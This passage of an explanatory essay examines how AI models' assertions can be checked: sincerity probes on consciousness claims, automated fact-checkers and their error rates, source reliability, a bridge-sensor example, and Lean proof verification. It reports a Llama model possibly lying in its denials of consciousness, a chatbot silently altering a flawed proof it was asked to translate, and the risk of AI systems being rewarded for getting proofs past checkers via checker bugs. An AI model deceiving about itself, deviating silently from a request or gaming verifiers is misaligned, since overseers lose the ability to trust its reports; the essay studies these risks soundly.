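A second finding by Berg and colleagues is harder to reconcile with sincere denials of consciousness. When they suppressed features associated with deception and role-play inside a Llama model, the model claimed to be conscious more often. This could mean that its ordinary denials are lies. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the intervention may instead change what the model represents, so that it believes it is conscious. They propose reading a truth probe while the features are suppressed, which would help to decide between these explanations.

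When asked about its own hearing, touch, smell and taste, GPT-OSS-20B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the probe's figure was higher, at 0.63. The model has none of these senses, but its written reasoning indicates that it often took "you" to mean the user. The probe may well have been right that the model was sincere, even if the model was answering a question about the user.

Even if a model understands every question correctly, the study tests what the model represents about itself, and a system can be sincere but wrong about its own consciousness. A low score means the model represents "I am conscious" much as it represents "large language models can secrete digital pheromones", one of the false claims in the training set. It could have learned this from what people write about language models, or from developers' training, without examining itself. After further training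 on thousands of documents describing models like it as conscious, it would probably represent itself as conscious and say so sincerely, as models did with other implanted claims, but the new score would not prove that the documents had made it conscious.

The probe also can't be calibrated on claims about consciousness. Its training examples needed known answers, and researchers haven't independently established whether any language model is conscious. If a model had experiences that influenced how it represents itself, its sincere reports would carry some information about them, but whether such an influence exists is also disputed. Kaiser and Enderby point out that a model could also monitor its own processing accurately without having any experiences.

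Other researchers examine how a model works rather than what it says about itself. Kaiser and Enderby describe a 2023 report in which Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed computational features that various theories associate with consciousness, and concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate. In 2026, Shiller and colleagues combined many theories into one probability estimate and found that the evidence was against language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. An engineer can check a model's internals for a feature on such a list, but whether that feature indicates consciousness depends on the theory it came from.

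## Checking assertions against sources, instruments and proofs

Most assertions can be checked against a document, an instrument or a proof, which can provide evidence that doesn't come from the model. Such evidence could reveal the misprint in the tourist brochure, or the closure on the day of the cracked cable. Whether a model is conscious is harder to check, because nobody yet knows what to examine. Outside checks can also be wrong, and some take far more time or money than reading a probe.

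### Checking one answer

Suppose a model writes: "The Alder Bridge, one of the loveliest in the region, opened in 1934. It has two lanes and is open to trucks." *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how several automatic fact-checkers would handle such an answer. An early one, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims, such as "the Alder Bridge opened in 1934" and "the Alder Bridge has two lanes".
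2. For each claim, the system sends queries to a web search engine.
3. The model reads the results and judges whether they support the claim. Suppose a newspaper from 1932 describes the opening ceremony, the county's website lists two lanes, and no page mentions trucks.
4. The system combines the verdicts into a score. Only the claim about lanes has support.

The claim that the bridge is one of the loveliest in the region is a matter of taste. VeriScore, a later system, extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves three. One of the three has support, a share of 1/3. But if the search had missed the newspaper and returned some of the two hundred web pages that copied the misprint, the false year would also have counted as supported, and the share would be 2/3.

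Searching for evidence on every claim is slow. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify the claims in about one pass, once another program has collected the evidence. FaStFact skips the search for some claims if a model's confidence in them is already high. It also uses longer passages, because the short excerpts in search results often leave out the relevant sentence.

### How often the checkers are right

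A checker can fail to find the evidence, or find it and misjudge it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates these errors by checking the same claims against a small collection of selected evidence and a much larger one. It includes claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. With the selected evidence, the checker was right about 42 of 66 false claims and 17 of 21 true ones. With the larger collection, it was right about 20 of the false claims and 14 of the true ones.

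The model got 24 false claims wrong when given the selected evidence. It received that evidence for nearly all the claims, so most of these were errors of judgment. It got 22 more wrong when it had to search the larger collection, partly because the collection had gaps. Fact-checkers had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, but the collection contained all the cited pages for only 39 of them. Search was much less of a problem for FEVER, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles. One checker was right about 57 of 66 FEVER claims with the selected evidence and 56 with the full collection.

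*DeepFact* (2026) tested checkers on claims from the long reports that AI research agents write. Its own checker was right about 83.4% of the claims, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best system that relies on short search results. DeepFact's checker would still misjudge about three claims in a report with twenty. The simpler systems tended to call a claim unsupported whenever their search failed, while the earlier agents too readily accepted documents that were merely on the same topic. Searching more deeply raised the cost of one agent, GPT-Researcher, from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, while its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

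"Unsupported" is also a weaker verdict than "false", because *DeepFact* uses it for claims that the evidence either contradicts or leaves open. In the example, the claims about 1934 and about trucks would both get this verdict, although the bridge may well be open to trucks.

Other benchmarks measure how often models' own answers are right. Google DeepMind (2025) published the FACTS suite in December, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8% overall. Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads AI rankings* lists the four parts of that score: 83.8% when the model could search, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% when it had to keep to a supplied document, and 46.1% on questions that involve images. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and 35% fewer from memory. These figures imply that the older model was wrong about 36% of the time on both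 parts, so the newer model improved more when it could search.

### Supported by a source, or true

VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* explains that FACTS divides factuality into two kinds. "Contextual factuality" is faithfulness to the data supplied with the question, while "world knowledge factuality" concerns answers from memory or the web. A model that reads the tourist brochure passes a test of the first kind if it answers "1934" and fails if it answers "1932".

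Whether a document supports a claim depends only on the two texts and what they mean. If both are in the prompt, the model has all the information needed to judge support, much as the Othello network could compute the board from the list of moves. A probe for support could therefore in principle always be right, which a probe for truth could not. But someone who wanted to know when the bridge opened would still have to check whether the brochure is accurate.

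Scientific papers are usually better sources than brochures, but they can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, reports that three of them were retracted because of a sign error. Before the retraction, a model that stated a theorem from one of these three papers and cited the paper would have passed any test of whether the source supported the assertion. The theorem may still be true, but the paper is no longer a good reason to believe it.

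Sources also go out of date. The exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. An accurate textbook from 2025 would support the statement that nobody has refuted it, but two papers did so in October 2026, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

A careful checker therefore looks at where a source got its information and when. If two hundred pages copied the date 1934 from one brochure, they count as one source. A single newspaper report by someone who attended the opening is better evidence.

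### Judging with and without evidence

*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares judging from memory with judging from evidence. Without evidence, the small model Qwen3-4B classified 52.0% of claims correctly, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o classified 53.2% correctly. A checker that combines Qwen3-4B with live web search got 76.4% right, slightly more than two systems that used far larger models and a prepared collection of evidence (75.2% and 72.4%).

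The scores without evidence are doubtful support for the view in *ClaimCheck* that models encode a fair amount of knowledge about which claims are true. In the AVeriTeC sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 66 of the 100 claims with evidence were false. If the proportion was similar in *ClaimCheck*, a program that rejected every claim would have beaten both models. A score near 50% may reflect some knowledge combined with a poor estimate of how many such claims are false, but it isn't strong evidence of either.

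The comparison also relies on the models' written verdicts, and a probe might have extracted more from their activations. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) found that the most advanced models encode nearly all the facts they tested but often fail to recall them. Search may therefore help partly by supplying facts that the model has encoded but can't recall. But the model can't have encoded the facts of an event that happened after its training.

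FaStFact's method of skipping searches combines the two approaches. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 150 of them false, and is confident about 700 of the claims, 21 of which are false. At $0.18 per claim, checking only the other 300 costs $54 instead of $180 and covers 129 of the 150 false claims. The remaining 21 are confident errors, such as "1934", that detectors of false answers also tend to miss. To estimate how many of these errors there are, the developer has to check a random sample of the skipped claims.

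### A sensor on the bridge

*Look It Up* (2025) studied models with built-in web search. Search substantially improved accuracy at a low cost, and for stable facts a single search was usually worth the cost. For facts that change quickly, further searches helped less and less. *Look It Up* recommends that developers use separate tools to supply models with live data.

For the Alder Bridge, such a tool could be a sensor on the barrier and a program that adds the sensor's latest reading to every prompt. On the day of the cracked cable, the noon prompt would include "barrier down", and the model could then answer that the bridge is closed.

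How much the reading is worth depends on the sensor's errors and on how often the bridge closes. Suppose the sensor is right 99% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed, and the bridge is open at noon on 98 days in 100. Then

P(closed | "barrier down") = (0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0198 / 0.0296 ≈ 0.67.

One in three "barrier down" readings is a false alarm because closures are rare. When the reading is "barrier up", the bridge is open about 99.98% of the time.

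If the model uses the reading, a person who sees only its activations could now learn that the bridge is closed, as long as the sensor works. Suppose a wire in the sensor breaks at 10:55, and the program keeps adding the last reading it received, "barrier up", to the prompt. The inspector closes the bridge at eleven. The prompt at noon is then the same as on an ordinary day, and so are the activations. As in the original example, a person who sees only the activations can't tell that the bridge is closed.

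Someone can judge the assertion by looking at internal states alone, but that judgment is reliable only if the connection between the barrier and the prompt works. An engineer can test the connection by lowering the barrier and checking whether the reading changes. A second sensor would also help, since the model could detect a disagreement between the two, although one power cut might freeze both.

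Someone who wants to know about the bridge might as well read "barrier down" in the prompt, which is easier than reading activations and at least as informative. The activations are more useful for finding out whether the model used the sensor's reading. A model can ignore a tool, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the rigged calculator. It was right to do so, but a model that had learned from its training text that the bridge is nearly always open could also ignore a working sensor.

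### What a proof checker verifies

A correct proof is enough to establish a mathematical theorem, with no need for a sensor. A computer can check every step of the proof if someone writes it in a sufficiently exact language, and Lean is now the most widely used. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the program, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to make sure that the proof has no gaps. The kernel doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the proof, so the result of the check would be the same even if the model had been guessing or had represented the theorem as false.

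The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows what this kind of check covers. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each additional variable doubles the work. In the form given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is:

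There is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) · L^O(1).

Here L is the length of the puzzle, and L^O(1) is some fixed power of it. The hypothesis is false if, for every c > 0, some algorithm runs within that time, even if different values of c need different algorithms. Under another version, the "uniform" hypothesis, no single algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Finding such an algorithm would refute both versions, because its exponent eventually drops below cn for every c. A collection of different algorithms might refute only the first. "For every c there is an algorithm" and "there is an algorithm that works for every c" are therefore different theorems, and a person translating the result into Lean could easily write the wrong one.

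Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026 and that OpenAI verified it with Lean the next day. Lean's check established that the theorem, as written in the code, follows from the axioms, but a person had to read the statement to judge whether it was the theorem people had in mind. Szeider did so in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem. Either limit is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean check wouldn't support a model's assertion of the stronger one.

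People also have to work out what the theorem implies. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* discusses an algorithm whose exponent is at most some constant times n · log log n / √(log n). Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, we can divide this by n to see how it compares with trying every choice:

| Number of variables n | Exponent divided by n |
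|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 16/256 ≈ 0.06 |

The ratio goes to zero, which is enough for the refutation, but extremely slowly. By Szeider's calculation, the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main theorem's limit just tries every choice on all puzzles with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The statement "computers can now solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly thanks to this algorithm" is therefore false, although the proof is correct.

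### When the formal statement is wrong

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger that a formal statement differs from the intended one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false.

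Lean accepts a false statement as well formed but would reject any attempted proof of it, so a mistake that makes a statement false tends to come to light. This check doesn't tend to expose a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove, or a proof of a different statement. Xena estimates that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.) One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

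Experts can usually read a statement and tell whether it is right, unless it depends on too many new definitions. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct is the proof itself, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A trusted library can reduce the problem. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed that Claude had proved that same statement.

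AI systems now write most of this code for people who may not be able to read it. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that someone who doesn't know Lean can't know what they have formalized.

A correct theorem can also come with a bad written argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) told a chatbot to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and would be negative at x = 0. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The researchers found similar differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and its Lean code, which proves some intermediate steps in another way. The Lean check establishes OpenAI's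 theorem, but if a model asserts that the paper's argument is valid, someone has to check that separately.

### Trusting the checkers

A skeptic could object that these checks also rely on something people have to trust. The fact-checker trusts a newspaper, the engineer a dial, and the mathematician a message that Lean has accepted the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes this point about Lean in his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers believing them on that basis to be basically an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians know a result only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

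In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" that exploited the bug. It claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published the disproof on 25 July, another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of that report.

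No check is beyond doubt, but a check is much better evidence when its errors don't coincide with the model's. If a model makes 100 false assertions and an independent check misses one in twenty, only five go undetected. If the check relies on a source with the same misprint the model learned from, it misses every error that came from the misprint. A probe of the model's internal states has the same weakness whenever the model has learned the error.

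Mathematicians use independence in the same way. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to the Hindustan Times article. But this independence can fail if someone searches for weaknesses. A second checker, nanoda, didn't have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Developers who reward an AI system for getting proofs past the checkers are running such a search, even if they don't intend to.

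People can also check whether the Alder Bridge is open by going there. On the day of the cracked cable, drivers will have to turn around at the barrier even if the website, the sensor and the model all indicate that the bridge is open.
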